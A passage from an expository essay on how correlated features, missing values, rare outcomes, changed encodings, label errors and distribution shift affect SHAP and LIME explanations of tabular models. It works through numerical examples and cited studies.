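Suppose a bank's model uses age and years of employment, and the applicant is 16 and has never worked. To find v(S) when only age is known, Kernel SHAP keeps the age of 16 and takes the other values from a background row. If that row belongs to a 52-year-old, the model receives a 16-year-old with 30 years of employment. LIME produces similar rows because it draws each column separately. Even when occupation is a single column, as Patel notes, LIME draws it without regard to the person's other values.

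The model returns a number for the impossible applicant, but no training case ever constrained that number. Take two decision trees that predict default:

- Tree A first checks employment. Anyone with more than 20 years gets a risk of 5%. Of the rest, people under 25 get 30% and everyone else gets 15%.
- Tree B first checks age. Anyone under 25 gets 30%. Of the rest, people with more than 20 years of employment get 5% and everyone else gets 15%.

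Nobody under 25 has worked for more than 20 years, so trees A and B give the same prediction for every real person. But for the 16-year-old with 30 years of employment, tree A predicts 5% and tree B predicts 30%.

This difference changes the SHAP values of real applicants. Suppose 20% of customers are under 25, 30% have worked for more than 20 years, and 50% are in neither group. The average prediction is then 15%, and a young applicant's prediction of 30% is 15 percentage points above it. Standard SHAP attributes 9.75 of those points to age and 5.25 to employment for tree A, but 13.5 to age and 1.5 to employment for tree B. A model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs can therefore make an explanation misrepresent how the model treats real cases.

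When features are strongly correlated, combining values from different cases often produces unrealistic inputs. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9 and software takes each feature's value from a different case, about 35% of the resulting pairs fall outside the region that contains 99% of real cases. How much this matters depends on the model. A linear model applies the same linear relationship outside that region, while a tree or a neural network can predict almost anything there.

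### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

Standard SHAP produces these inputs because of how it fills in absent features. There are two main ways to do it, and they give different values of v(S):

- For marginal Shapley values, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The software keeps the known values x_S and draws the others from the background data, whatever the known values are.
- For conditional Shapley values, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The average covers only cases that share the known values, so a 16-year-old gets the employment history of other 16-year-olds.

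Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version and approximated it with the marginal one. Some researchers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational".

A simple model shows the difference. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and returns x₁ unchanged. The inputs are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation r. Both equal 1 in the case to be explained.

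| Features known | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | r |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when x₂ alone is known. The marginal version draws x₁ from the whole population, where its average is 0. The conditional version draws it from cases where x₂ is 1, and x₁ averages r in those cases.

In the marginal version, x₁ adds 1 whether it comes first or second and x₂ adds nothing, so the Shapley values are 1 and 0. In the conditional version, x₁ adds 1 when it comes first and 1 − r when it comes second, averaging 1 − r/2. The feature x₂ adds r when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, averaging r/2. At r = 0.9 the conditional values are 0.55 and 0.45, so the two features get almost equal credit although the model does not use x₂. When the features are uncorrelated, both versions give 1 and 0.

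The conditional values are harder to interpret when the features have opposite signs. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, the same calculation at r = 0.9 gives 1.45 for x₁ and −0.45 for x₂. Changing x₂ would have no effect on the prediction, but a reader could take the −0.45 to mean that x₂ lowered it.

### True to the model or true to the data

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the marginal version is correct. They distinguish an object's real features from the numbers fed into an algorithm. In the world, age may influence income, or both may depend on something else. Inside the computer, each input is a cause of the output, and an analyst can set one input without changing the others. To measure the effect of setting some inputs, the analyst should draw the rest from their usual joint distribution, which is what the marginal version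 does. This argument doesn't depend on how the features influence each other in the world. Janzing and his co-authors also warn against trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of conditional averages.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, had set out to make that improvement. They treat the conditional values as correct and the assumption of independence as a source of error. In a simulation with ten skewed features, the mean absolute error was 1.182 for Kernel SHAP, 1.181 for Tree SHAP and 0.199 for the best of their own methods. These figures measure distance from the conditional values, so they can't settle the dispute. Someone who accepts Janzing's definition would expect a good method to score badly on this test. The simulation does show that the two definitions can give very different numbers.

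*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on what the user wants to know. A rejected loan applicant wants to know how the bank's model treated the application, so the explanation should be true to the model, and marginal values suit that purpose. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about any one model. She needs an explanation that is true to the data, and conditional values suit her because they spread credit over all the genes that carry the relevant information.

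Chen and his colleagues tested both cases. For the loans, they trained a logistic regression on records from the lending site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, in order of rank. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This follows almost directly from the formula for linear models, because a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly how far the log odds move when the feature is set to its average. The test also measures only the model's prediction, and an applicant who changes a feature may improve that prediction without becoming less likely to default.

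The gene experiment is more informative because the correct answer did not come from either formula. The researchers took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values.

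Conditional values can also give credit to a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people in a US health survey from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received credit because it correlates with the other features. Janzing would consider that a plain error. Chen and colleagues think it could help detect bias, because a model may depend indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out, but they add that a simple correlation analysis could find the same thing.

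*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, in which the treatment of absent features depends on why the features are correlated. If x₁ and x₂ share a common cause, changing one does not affect the other, so the causal values equal the marginal ones. If each feature influences the other, the causal values equal the conditional ones. In the example above, x₂ would get 0.45 if it were a cause of x₁ and zero if it were only an effect. This method requires the analyst to know the causal relationships, which nobody knows for most columns in a bank's or hospital's database.

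Oliveira e Silva and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there was still little consensus about which kind of Shapley value to use in practice. They left causal versions out of their comparison because these require assumptions and extra models that often do not suit systems that must answer quickly. I conclude that readers cannot interpret a SHAP chart of correlated data until they know which kind of Shapley value it uses.

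### Why conditional values are hard to estimate

Even a user who prefers conditional values may be unable to get good ones. Marginal values require only a sample of background rows, while conditional values require, for every subset S, the distribution of the remaining features among people who share the values in S. The direct approach is to look for such people in the data, but they become scarce as S grows. Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers and sorts each feature into ten equal groups. If the features are independent, a customer falls into the same groups as about one other person on five features. Correlation makes matches more common for typical customers, but less so for the unusual ones whose cases are most likely to need explaining.

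Aas and colleagues used a softer form of matching that gives more weight to training cases closer to the applicant on the known features. It worked well when few features were known and badly when more were. Their best method therefore used matching for subsets of up to three features and assumed a normal distribution for larger ones. Fitting a normal distribution requires estimating only averages and correlations, but 1,000 features have 499,500 correlations, and categorical features such as occupation fit the assumption poorly.

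Matching also has a setting for how quickly the weight falls with distance. If it falls too quickly, the average depends on only a few people. If it falls very slowly, everyone counts almost equally and the result is close to the marginal value. A user could therefore believe the software has accounted for correlation when it mostly hasn't.

Calculating conditional values is also slow. Chen and his co-authors needed six hours on a laptop to prepare them for their gene experiment, even though they used a linear model and assumed normally distributed features. With marginal values, they recovered the genes about as well in seconds, but this meant replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features.

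Adding up the attributions of correlated features can remove the difference between the two versions. In the example with r = 0.9, the two features total 1 in either version (1 + 0 or 0.55 + 0.45), so a chart that shows only the total looks the same for both. Aas and her colleagues tried this on a mortgage model with 28 features describing customers' account balances and transactions. They sorted the features into 12 groups by correlation and summed the values in each group, but the two versions still differed. For one customer, the same group was the largest reason for a higher risk of default in the conditional estimate and the largest reason for a lower risk in Kernel SHAP. Nobody knows the true conditional values for real data like these, so the researchers prefer their own estimate on the basis of the simulations.

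### Suppressor variables

The examples so far involve either impossible inputs or difficult estimates. Correlation can mislead a reader without either, in a table with two columns and a linear model that makes no mistakes. Suppose a sensor records a signal that is either 1 or −1, but electrical noise contaminates the reading. A second sensor records the noise alone:

x₁ = signal + noise, x₂ = noise

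The best way to recover the signal is to subtract x₂ from x₁, which leaves only the signal. The model therefore gives x₂ a weight of −1, equal in size to the weight of x₁, although x₂ is unrelated to the signal. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it improves a prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, predictions are right about 69% of the time using x₁ alone, half the time using x₂ alone, and always using both.

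*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives how common explanation methods behave on a slightly more general version of this problem, which Haufe and other co-authors introduced in 2014. LIME credits the suppressor because it approximately reproduces the model's weights, and both kinds of Shapley value credit the suppressor too. The table shows two cases in which the signal is 1 and the model correctly returns 1.

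| Noise | x₁ | x₂ | Marginal values (x₁, x₂) | Conditional values (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3, −2 | 0.82, 0.18 |
| −2 | −1 | −2 | −1, 2 | 0.38, 0.62 |

In the second case, both versions give the larger positive value to the sensor with no signal. Looking only at the top feature would make the error worse. Choosing the conditional version doesn't solve the problem either, because x₂ does help once x₁ is known.

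Counterfactual explanations have the same problem. For the first case, the smallest change that reaches the model's decision boundary lowers x₁ from 3 to 2.5 and raises x₂ from 2 to 2.5, so half of the suggested change is to the noise.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a given reading is more worrying in a young patient than in an old one, and a good model corrects for age. Its explanations will then show age lowering the predicted risk of older patients. A doctor who reads them as a list of risk factors would wrongly conclude that age protects against the disease.

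Whether the explanation is wrong depends on what it is for. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model from its statistical relation to the target. Crediting x₂ with influence is correct, because changing x₂ changes the model's output. A faithfulness test that removes x₂ and measures the extra error would also count it as important. But the credit is false if it means that x₂ is statistically related to the target. Haufe and colleagues argue that people who use explanations to check a model, make discoveries or choose treatments nearly always rely on this second meaning. That seems right for discoveries and treatments, but less convincing for an engineer who wants to know what will happen to the predictions if the noise sensor breaks, and so needs to be told that the model depends on it.

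Some methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. The simplest calculates the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the sensor example the output equals the signal, which doesn't vary with the noise, so x₂ scores zero. Wilming and colleagues say such methods succeed because they use the correlations in the training data, which LIME and marginal SHAP ignore. Their proof covers only one linear problem with two features, though, and they expect real suppressors to have some relation to the target. The covariance is also a single figure for the whole dataset, so it can't explain an individual prediction.

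### Equally accurate models that rely on different features

Correlation also affects which model a team explains. Suppose two laboratory tests measure the same underlying kidney function, each with its own small error, and their results correlate at 0.9. A model that uses only one of the tests, whichever it is, can account for 90% of the variation in kidney function. Using both raises this to 95%, but if the model predicts a noisy outcome such as death within a year, the improvement might go unnoticed. A different sample of patients could be enough to make a Lasso select one test instead of the other.

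Researchers call a collection of models that perform about equally well a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a patient who scores 1 on both tests (in standard deviations above average), the two single-test models both predict 0.9. Marginal Shapley values assign all of this prediction to the first test in one model and to the second test in the other. Conditional Shapley values assign 0.495 to the test the model uses and 0.405 to the other. A clinician who sees a chart of either model's values learns little about which test matters medically, because the hospital could just as well have deployed the other model.

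The choice between marginal and conditional values matters more when two models agree on every input that can occur, as the decision trees in the default example do. Their conditional values are identical (about 12.9 points for age and 2.1 for employment) because the calculation uses only combinations of age and employment that can occur. Their marginal values differ only because the trees make different predictions for teenagers with decades of employment.

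Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) examined whether explanations can help a team choose between similar models in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. They want an explanation to change when the model makes its decisions differently, and to stay the same when only the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs changes. Several common scores for explanations fail the first requirement. Some of them compare the ranking and signs of an explanation's features with those of a linear model's coefficients. With these scores, the same explanation scores best for a model with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 and for one with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3, although the first model relies relatively more on its first feature.

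AXE, a proposed score for explanations, never gives the model artificial inputs. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest for a case, finds the real cases most similar on those features alone, and uses the model's outputs for these neighbours to guess its output for the original case. The score is the share of correct guesses.

The researchers tested AXE on ten models built from the German Credit, COMPAS and Communities datasets. They knew that each model decided realistic cases by race or sex. For each model, they wrote some explanations by hand that named the feature it used and others that named a feature it did not use. AXE gave the true explanation the higher score for all ten models. Two older scores, which measure how much the output changes when the features are altered, failed for three and seven models, respectively.

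This is a good result for AXE, but a narrow one. The competing explanations came from the researchers rather than from LIME or SHAP, so the test compares ways of scoring explanations and doesn't show that either method can tell similar models apart. The winning score was the researchers' own, and every model relied on a single feature. An example in the same paper gives some reason to doubt the methods themselves. Four methods, including LIME and SHAP, were used to explain one neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. SHAP counted body mass index as evidence against diabetes, LIME and a third method counted it as evidence for diabetes, and the fourth ranked a measure of family history first. If explanations of one model differ this much between methods, a difference between the explanations of two models may come from the method rather than the models.

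Strong correlation would make the task harder for AXE too. Suppose a model predicts yes whenever x₂ is above average, and an explanation wrongly gives x₁ as the deciding feature. At a correlation of 0.9, x₁ and x₂ are on the same side of their averages in 86% of cases, so the false explanation could score about 0.86 while the true one scores close to 1. At a correlation of 0.99, the false explanation could score about 0.95, and a small sample might not be enough to tell the two explanations apart.

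## Noise, missing values, rare outcomes and changed encodings

In the examples of correlated features, we assumed that every value was present and correct. Hospital and bank records contain gaps and mistakes, the outcome of interest is often rare, and engineers recode columns before giving them to a model. These can all change an explanation, but in different ways. For example, filling gaps in the training data changes the model itself, while filling a gap in one patient's record changes only the model's input.

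### Missing values

Most models need a number in every cell, so teams fill in missing values, a step called imputation. The simplest method is to use the column's average. More elaborate methods predict each missing value from the patient's other values.

Suppose a risk score equals the patient's creatinine, measured in standard deviations from the average. Urea has a correlation of 0.9 with creatinine but no effect of its own on the score. A random half of the patients have no creatinine result. An analyst fills in the missing results, fits a linear regression on both tests, and calculates marginal SHAP values for two patients whose urea is one standard deviation above average. Each pair of numbers gives creatinine, then urea.

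| How the analyst fills the gaps | Coefficients | SHAP values if creatinine is 1 | SHAP values if creatinine is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gaps to fill | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Not applicable |
| Column average | 0.32, 0.76 | 0.32, 0.76 | 0, 0.76 |
| Prediction from urea | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.90, 0 |

Filling in missing creatinine values with the column average makes half of the patients appear to have normal creatinine however ill they are, so the regression relies on urea instead. This changes the explanation even for patients who had both tests. Predicting the missing values from urea restores the correct coefficients, but the chart for a patient who never had a creatinine test then attributes the whole risk to creatinine. The SHAP values in every row are faithful to the fitted model.

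The zero in the last column holds for linear models in general. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) proved it for a model with one feature in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*. In that model, the SHAP value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, and that distance is zero when a gap is filled with the average. A reader of the chart can't tell this zero from the zero of a patient whose creatinine really is average. Charts of overall importance average the absolute SHAP values over many cases, including these zeros, so a column with many gaps tends to look unimportant.

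Vo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they deleted between 20% and 80% of the values at random from California housing, MNIST and two small datasets on diabetes and types of glass. They filled the gaps in six ways and measured how far the SHAP values moved from those for the complete data, averaging over ten repeats. With 20% of the California data missing, filling the gaps with the average gave a squared error of 0.175 in the SHAP values. DIMV, which predicts each missing value by assuming the data are normally distributed, reduced the error to 0.054. Latitude was the most important feature in the complete data, but after the deletions median income came first under every method.

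The method that gives the most accurate predictions isn't always the one that best preserves the explanation. In the same test, missForest, which fills gaps using random forests, gave the most accurate house-price predictions (a squared error of 0.174, against 0.239 for DIMV), but its SHAP values were slightly further from the originals than DIMV's. The contrast was sharper in the glass data with 40% of the values missing. MICE, which predicts each incomplete column from the others in turn, filled the gaps with values about twice as far from the true ones as the column averages were (1.617 against 0.782), yet its SHAP values were closer to the originals than those produced using column averages (0.063 against 0.080). That dataset has only 214 rows, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

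Some models accept missing values directly. XGBoost, a widely used method that builds ensembles of trees, learns at each split which branch they should follow. Vo and colleagues report that this distorted SHAP values more than any method of filling in the gaps, with an error of 0.354 on the California data when 20% of values were missing. The comparison may be unfair, because they describe their benchmark as a linear regression, and a tree model would differ from it even on complete data. The California error was almost the same (0.346) when 80% of values were missing, which suggests that most of it came from the change of model. On the diabetes data, however, the error rose from 0.063 to 0.224 over the same range, so the missing values probably caused some of it.

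All these deletions were random, but gaps in medical records usually aren't. A doctor may not order a creatinine test because the patient seems healthy, so a missing result can itself be evidence. A model that uses this evidence may predict well, and a faithful explanation will then attribute part of the prediction to the missing value. Filling the gap hides the evidence unless the team adds a column that records which values were missing.

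### Gaps that differ between sites

When hospitals pool their data, some may be missing whole columns because each hospital runs its own tests. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied this case for a fixed model in *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*. Their Shapley values divide up the model's overall accuracy rather than a single prediction, so v(S) is how well the model predicts when only the features in S are available.

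Filling a column's missing entries with its average biases estimates of how much that column contributes to a model's predictions. If a third of the patients come from a hospital that doesn't measure blood pressure, they all receive the same figure, which can't help a linear model tell them apart. Blood pressure then appears to contribute nothing for those patients. Adding more patients from that hospital makes the estimate less variable but doesn't reduce the bias.

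Their alternative, FUSHAP, starts from the one site with complete records. It uses them to estimate how much each patient's record shifts the Shapley estimate, and how well the features available elsewhere predict that shift. It then uses the patients at the other sites to correct for chance differences in the small complete sample, and drops any site that differs too much. The table compares FUSHAP's squared errors with those from filling gaps with the average and from ignoring the incomplete sites. The scales differ between datasets.

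| Data and model | Complete site only | All sites, gaps filled | FUSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, linear | 0.175 | 0.118 | 0.052 |
| Simulation, with interactions | 0.550 | 0.129 | 0.065 |
| Simulation, irregular curves | 0.061 | 0.062 | 0.020 |
| Beijing air quality, linear (thousandths) | 42.7 | 12.1 | 5.8 |
| Beijing air quality, neural network (thousandths) | 39.0 | 23.3 | 8.8 |
| Alzheimer's patients, linear | 6.83 | 6.23 | 1.03 |
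| Alzheimer's patients, neural network | 7.07 | 21.53 | 1.79 |

In the simulations, filling in the missing values produced up to 3.1 times the error of FUSHAP, but it was usually better than discarding the incomplete sites, or about as good. It was also much better than discarding them on the air-quality data. On the Alzheimer's data, it was worse than discarding them for three of the four models that Li and colleagues tested, and it tripled the error for the neural network. Using only the 300 complete records gave a better explanation of that model than adding more than 11,000 records with filled-in values. The researchers had deleted three of the nine features at each site so that they could check the answers.

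Some of the error in the simulations came from differences between the sites' populations rather than from filling in missing values. In the model with interactions, pooling the sites with nothing missing still produced half the squared bias. The simulated features were also independent of each other, so MICE had almost nothing to predict from, and it did no better than the column average. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that changing the method of filling doesn't help, but in the California experiment, where features are correlated, MICE had less than half the SHAP error of the column average when 20% of the values were missing. With 100 complete records, FUSHAP overfitted, but with 200 or more it improved on using the complete site alone.

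### Rare outcomes

A model of a rare outcome, such as loan default or cancer, can have a very large training table and still learn from only a few positive cases. Suppose 40% of all defaulters had a late payment in the previous year. In a sample of 1,130 defaulters, the observed share will usually fall between 37% and 43%. In a sample of 38, it will usually fall between 24% and 56%. A model trained on the small sample may treat late payments as a strong or weak signal depending on which defaulters the sample includes, and its explanations will vary in the same way.

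In *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024) made defaults progressively rarer in data on UK residential mortgages from 2016 to 2020 and found that both LIME and SHAP became less stable. Two public credit datasets gave similar results. They used random forests and XGBoost, and their stability measures included the two scores that Visani and colleagues had proposed for LIME.

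*Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit, 2025) extended the test to cost-sensitive models, which learn to avoid expensive mistakes instead of treating all mistakes alike. In this study, accepting a borrower who defaults costs 75% of the loan, while refusing a good borrower costs the lost revenue, adjusted for what the bank expects from lending to someone else.

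The researchers used four public credit datasets with between 1,000 and 112,915 loans. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Set aside 300 loans to explain.
2. Draw a training sample in which a chosen share of loans default, from 1% to 30%, while keeping the sample size constant.
3. Train the model and compute SHAP and LIME values for the 300 loans.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 25 sets of explanations for each default rate.

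They measured stability in two ways. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of a feature's importance over the 25 runs, divided by its mean and averaged over features. Sequential rank agreement is based on each feature's position in the ranking. If income comes second, third and fourth in three runs, the variance of its rank is 1, and the score averages this variance over every feature that reached the top ten in any run. Both measures are zero when the runs agree perfectly. The coefficient of variation counts every feature equally, so a feature that hardly matters can make an explanation look unstable if its tiny importance doubles from one run to the next.

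Ballegeer and colleagues found that explanations were significantly less stable for the cost-sensitive models than for the ordinary ones, especially when defaults were rare. A likely reason is that a few large loans dominate the training. A missed default on a loan of 100,000 counts as much as 20 missed defaults on loans of 5,000, so the model in effect learns from even fewer defaulters.

The savings that come with this instability depend on how they are measured. Compared with predicting the average default rate for everyone, the cost-sensitive version of XGBoost cut expected costs by 55% and the ordinary version by 29%. When measured by actual decisions to lend or refuse, the savings were 49.1% and 47.5%. The cost-sensitive version also predicted probabilities poorly. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, was 0.202, worse than the 0.143 from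 giving every applicant the average rate. SHAP values are in the units of the model's output, so a value of 0.10 from such a model doesn't mean ten percentage points of default risk. Rebalancing the training data, which fraud teams sometimes take as far as a 50/50 split, also shifts the output.

The design probably exaggerates how much rarity alone matters. The home-equity dataset has about 1,130 defaulters left for training after the 300 test loans are set aside, and the researchers fixed the sample size so that a default rate of 30% would use all of them. If they sampled without replacement, all 25 training sets at that rate contained the same defaulters. At a rate of 1%, each set contained about 38 defaulters, and two sets would typically have only one in common. Models trained on different defaulters will disagree more than models trained on the same ones. A bank that retrains on new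 customers uses different defaulters each time, so its explanations may be less stable than the experiment suggests, even when defaults are common.

### Changed encodings

An engineer may pass age to a model in years, in ten-year bands, or as "under 40" and "over 40". Patel describes 2025 work by Hwang and co-authors showing that such choices can change SHAP values substantially, and that somebody could exploit this to make a discriminatory model look neutral. Patel also ran an experiment to compare the size of the change with the random variation between two runs of the same explainer.

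Patel trained the random forest on the exact ages in the Adult dataset and left it unchanged. Before the forest received a case, the software sorted the person's age into one of three, five or ten bins and replaced it with the bin's midpoint. The bins either had equal widths or held roughly equal numbers of people. With three bins, everyone from 17 to 41 became 29.2 when the widths were equal, and everyone from 44 upwards became 67 when the numbers of people were roughly equal.

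The table shows SHAP results for the 120 cases that Patel explained. A change counts as large if it exceeds 95% of the differences between repeated runs on unbinned data.

| Bins for age | Predicted class changed | Median change in age's SHAP value (percentage points) | Change relative to run-to-run noise | Large change, same class | Rank correlation of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 5.8% | 2.15 | 59 times | 94% | 0.979 |
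| 5, equal width | 1.7% | 0.33 | 9 times | 73% | 0.993 |
| 10, equal width | 0.8% | 0.12 | 3 times | 52% | 1.000 |
| 3, equal size | 1.7% | 0.62 | 17 times | 90% | 0.993 |
| 5, equal size | 3.3% | 0.36 | 10 times | 85% | 0.993 |
| 10, equal size | 0.8% | 0.09 | 2 times | 45% | 1.000 |

Between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in age's SHAP value while their predicted class stayed the same. The usual check would not have revealed this, because the model's ability to rank people by income hardly fell (from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst, on a scale where 1 is perfect). The feature rankings also barely changed, and the top three features were typically identical. But with age in three equal-width bins, its rank moved by at least one place for 80% of people.

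Kernel SHAP's values barely varied between runs, so a change could be large relative to that noise and still be trivial. With ten bins of equal size, the median change was less than a tenth of a percentage point. Only the coarsest binning changed the values enough that it might affect a reader, and only one who looks at the size of the bars as well as their order.

LIME's value for age moved by more than its own noise in only two of the six conditions, both with three bins. That doesn't make LIME more reliable, because its run-to-run variation was already larger. Patel offers several possible reasons for the difference. SHAP values must add up to the prediction minus the base value, so any change in the prediction must appear in some feature's value, whereas LIME can absorb it in the constant term of its line. LIME also draws its altered ages in years and then fits a straight line to a model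 that now responds to age in steps, which may smooth out the steps. By default, LIME sorts numerical columns in tables into quartiles before fitting. Patel switched this off, but a user who leaves it on is already reading an explanation of binned data.

Patel proved that binning age in front of the model gives the same SHAP values as explaining the original model for a person with the binned age, against background data with binned ages. If the software replaces an age of 20 with 29.2, SHAP explains the prediction for someone aged 29.2. Much of the change in SHAP values may therefore be correct, since the model received a different input. The experiment can't separate this from any effect of the encoding on the explainer.

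The study is a preprint on one feature of one dataset with one kind of model, and Patel warns against applying the figures to other settings. A company that changed its encoding would also normally retrain the model. When Patel retrained the forest on data with five equal-size bins and explained its predictions for 60 people, the change in age's share of the total attribution was about twice as large as with the unchanged forest.

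### Wrong labels and measurement error

Mistakes in the training labels change what the model learns. Suppose 10% of loans, chosen at random, have the wrong label. An applicant whose true probability of default is p then has a probability of 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p of being labelled a defaulter, and a model that fits the labels well will predict that figure. The applicant in the first loan example had a base value of 0.20, SHAP values of 0.15 for income and 0.30 for debt, and a prediction of 0.65. With the noisy labels, these become 0.26, 0.12, 0.24 and 0.62. Every SHAP value shrinks by a fifth, and the ranking stays the same.

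Models trained on real data also memorise some of the labelling mistakes. A leaf in Patel's forest can hold as few as ten training cases, so one wrong label can move that leaf's estimate by about ten percentage points. Averaging over 200 trees reduces this effect, but a single large tree has no such averaging.

Label errors do more harm when they depend on a feature. Suppose two clinics have equal numbers of patients, and 20% of the patients at each have a disease. Clinic A tests everybody. Clinic B tests a random half and records the rest as healthy, so only 10% of its patients are diagnosed. If nothing else predicts the disease, the model gives patients of clinic A a risk of 20% and those of clinic B a risk of 10%. The base value is 15%, so the clinic feature gets a SHAP value of +5 percentage points for patients of clinic A and −5 for those of clinic B.

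That explanation is faithful to the model. If an engineer changes a patient's clinic from B to A, the prediction rises by ten points, as the two SHAP values imply. But the explanation is useless as a statement about the disease, which is equally common at both clinics. An explanation is unfaithful when the model's output does not respond as the explanation implies. LIME's poorly fitting line in Patel's experiment has this problem whether or not the census labels are right, and an engineer can discover it by querying the model. Querying the model cannot reveal that clinic B tests only half its patients, so somebody has to ask the clinic. The inflated rate of reoffending in COMPAS is also a fault in the data that queries cannot reveal.

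Measurement error in the features also shifts importance towards whatever the organisation measures well. Suppose a borrower's risk depends only on income, and account turnover has a correlation of 0.9 with income but no effect of its own. If the bank measures both exactly, a linear model gives them coefficients of 1 and 0. If applicants instead report their own income, with random errors that have half the variance of income, the coefficients become 0.28 and 0.65. Turnover will then appear in the bank's explanations as the main reason for most decisions. These explanations describe the model accurately, and an applicant who responds by moving money through the account may well get a better score without becoming a safer borrower.

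### Whether the model, the input or the explainer changed

An explanation can change because training produced a different model, because the model or the explainer received different data, or because the explainer samples randomly. The experiments in this section vary these three factors in different combinations.

| Experiment | Model | Data given to the model and explainer | Explainer's random draws |
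|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, deleted values | Retrained on filled data | Gaps filled | Not measured separately |
| Li and colleagues, several sites | Fixed | Gaps filled | Not measured separately |
| Ballegeer and colleagues, rare defaults | Retrained for every run | Same test loans, new background data | Not measured separately |
| Patel, binned ages | Fixed | Ages binned | Same draws in each comparison, noise measured separately |

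When Ballegeer and colleagues report unstable LIME and SHAP values for credit data, the 25 explanations of a loan describe 25 different models. If those models really do weigh the applicant's features differently, faithful explanations should differ too. The instability then comes mainly from training. Drawing more samples in LIME or SHAP will give a bank a more precise explanation of its model, but the model will still depend on which defaulters were in the training data. To reduce that dependence, the bank needs more defaults to train on, perhaps from earlier years, or a simpler model.

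Rerunning the explainer with a new seed on the same model and case shows whether its own randomness is changing the explanation. If it is, using more samples helps. When the input has changed, as with the binned ages, the new values may be right, and it helps to store the encoding and the method of filling gaps with each explanation. To tell whether the model or the input has changed, a team needs to run the old model on the new data, which it can't do if it overwrites the model at every retraining.

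## Data that change after the model is built

People change a dataset when they bin ages or delete values, but data also change because the world does. For example, a hospital may begin to admit older patients, or a recession may make the same borrowers more likely to default. Any such difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift.

### Covariate shift and concept drift

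In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same. In concept drift, that relation changes.

Suppose a bank's model correctly predicts that 20% of low-income borrowers and 5% of high-income borrowers will default. If the two groups are the same size, 12.5% of all borrowers default. An example of covariate shift would be the low-income group growing to 80% of borrowers, which would raise the overall default rate to 17% but leave the model's predictions correct for both groups. An example of concept drift would be a recession raising the groups' default rates to 30% and 10%. With the groups still equal in size, the overall rate would rise to 20%, and the model's predictions would be wrong for both groups.

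A random test split, like the one in the Turin lab's exercise, does not show either kind of shift, but a split by date or place could show both. Moving a model to a new place can harm its performance as much as the passing of time, as when a model that relies on a shortcut at one hospital fails at another.

Concept drift does not change a SHAP chart as long as the bank keeps its old model and background data. The same applicant gets the same prediction and the same SHAP values, so the chart still explains the model accurately, even though the model is now wrong. Covariate shift can change the chart if the bank updates its background data. Once the bank refits the model, either kind of shift can change the explanation.

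### One applicant and two backgrounds

SHAP values are relative to the background data, so updating that data can change them. Suppose a linear model adds 0.02 to a credit score for every thousand pounds of income, and an applicant earns 40 thousand pounds. If the average income in the background data is 30 thousand pounds, her income gets a SHAP value of 0.02 × (40 − 30) = +0.20. A few years later, the average applicant earns 45 thousand pounds, and the bank updates its background data. The same income now gets a SHAP value of 0.02 × (40 − 45) = −0.10.

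The model, the applicant and her score are the same in both charts. If the score is 0.60 and her other features are average, the first chart starts from a base value of 0.40 and adds 0.20, while the second starts from 0.70 and subtracts 0.10.

Both calculations are correct. The first compares her with the average applicant when the bank built the model, and the second compares her with the average applicant today. The change of sign doesn't mean that the model treats income differently, because a pay rise of five thousand pounds would add 0.10 to her score on either date. But a customer who received both charts without being told that they use different comparison groups could reasonably think that the bank had started to penalise people with her income.

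The right background depends on the purpose. A reviewer of an old refusal needs the applicants from the time of the decision, while a loan officer comparing today's applicants may prefer current ones. A team that tracks SHAP values over time has to keep the background fixed. If it updates the background every year, each feature's average SHAP value in a linear model is always zero, so the averages don't reflect the rise in income from 30 to 45 thousand.

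### Counterfactual advice that expires

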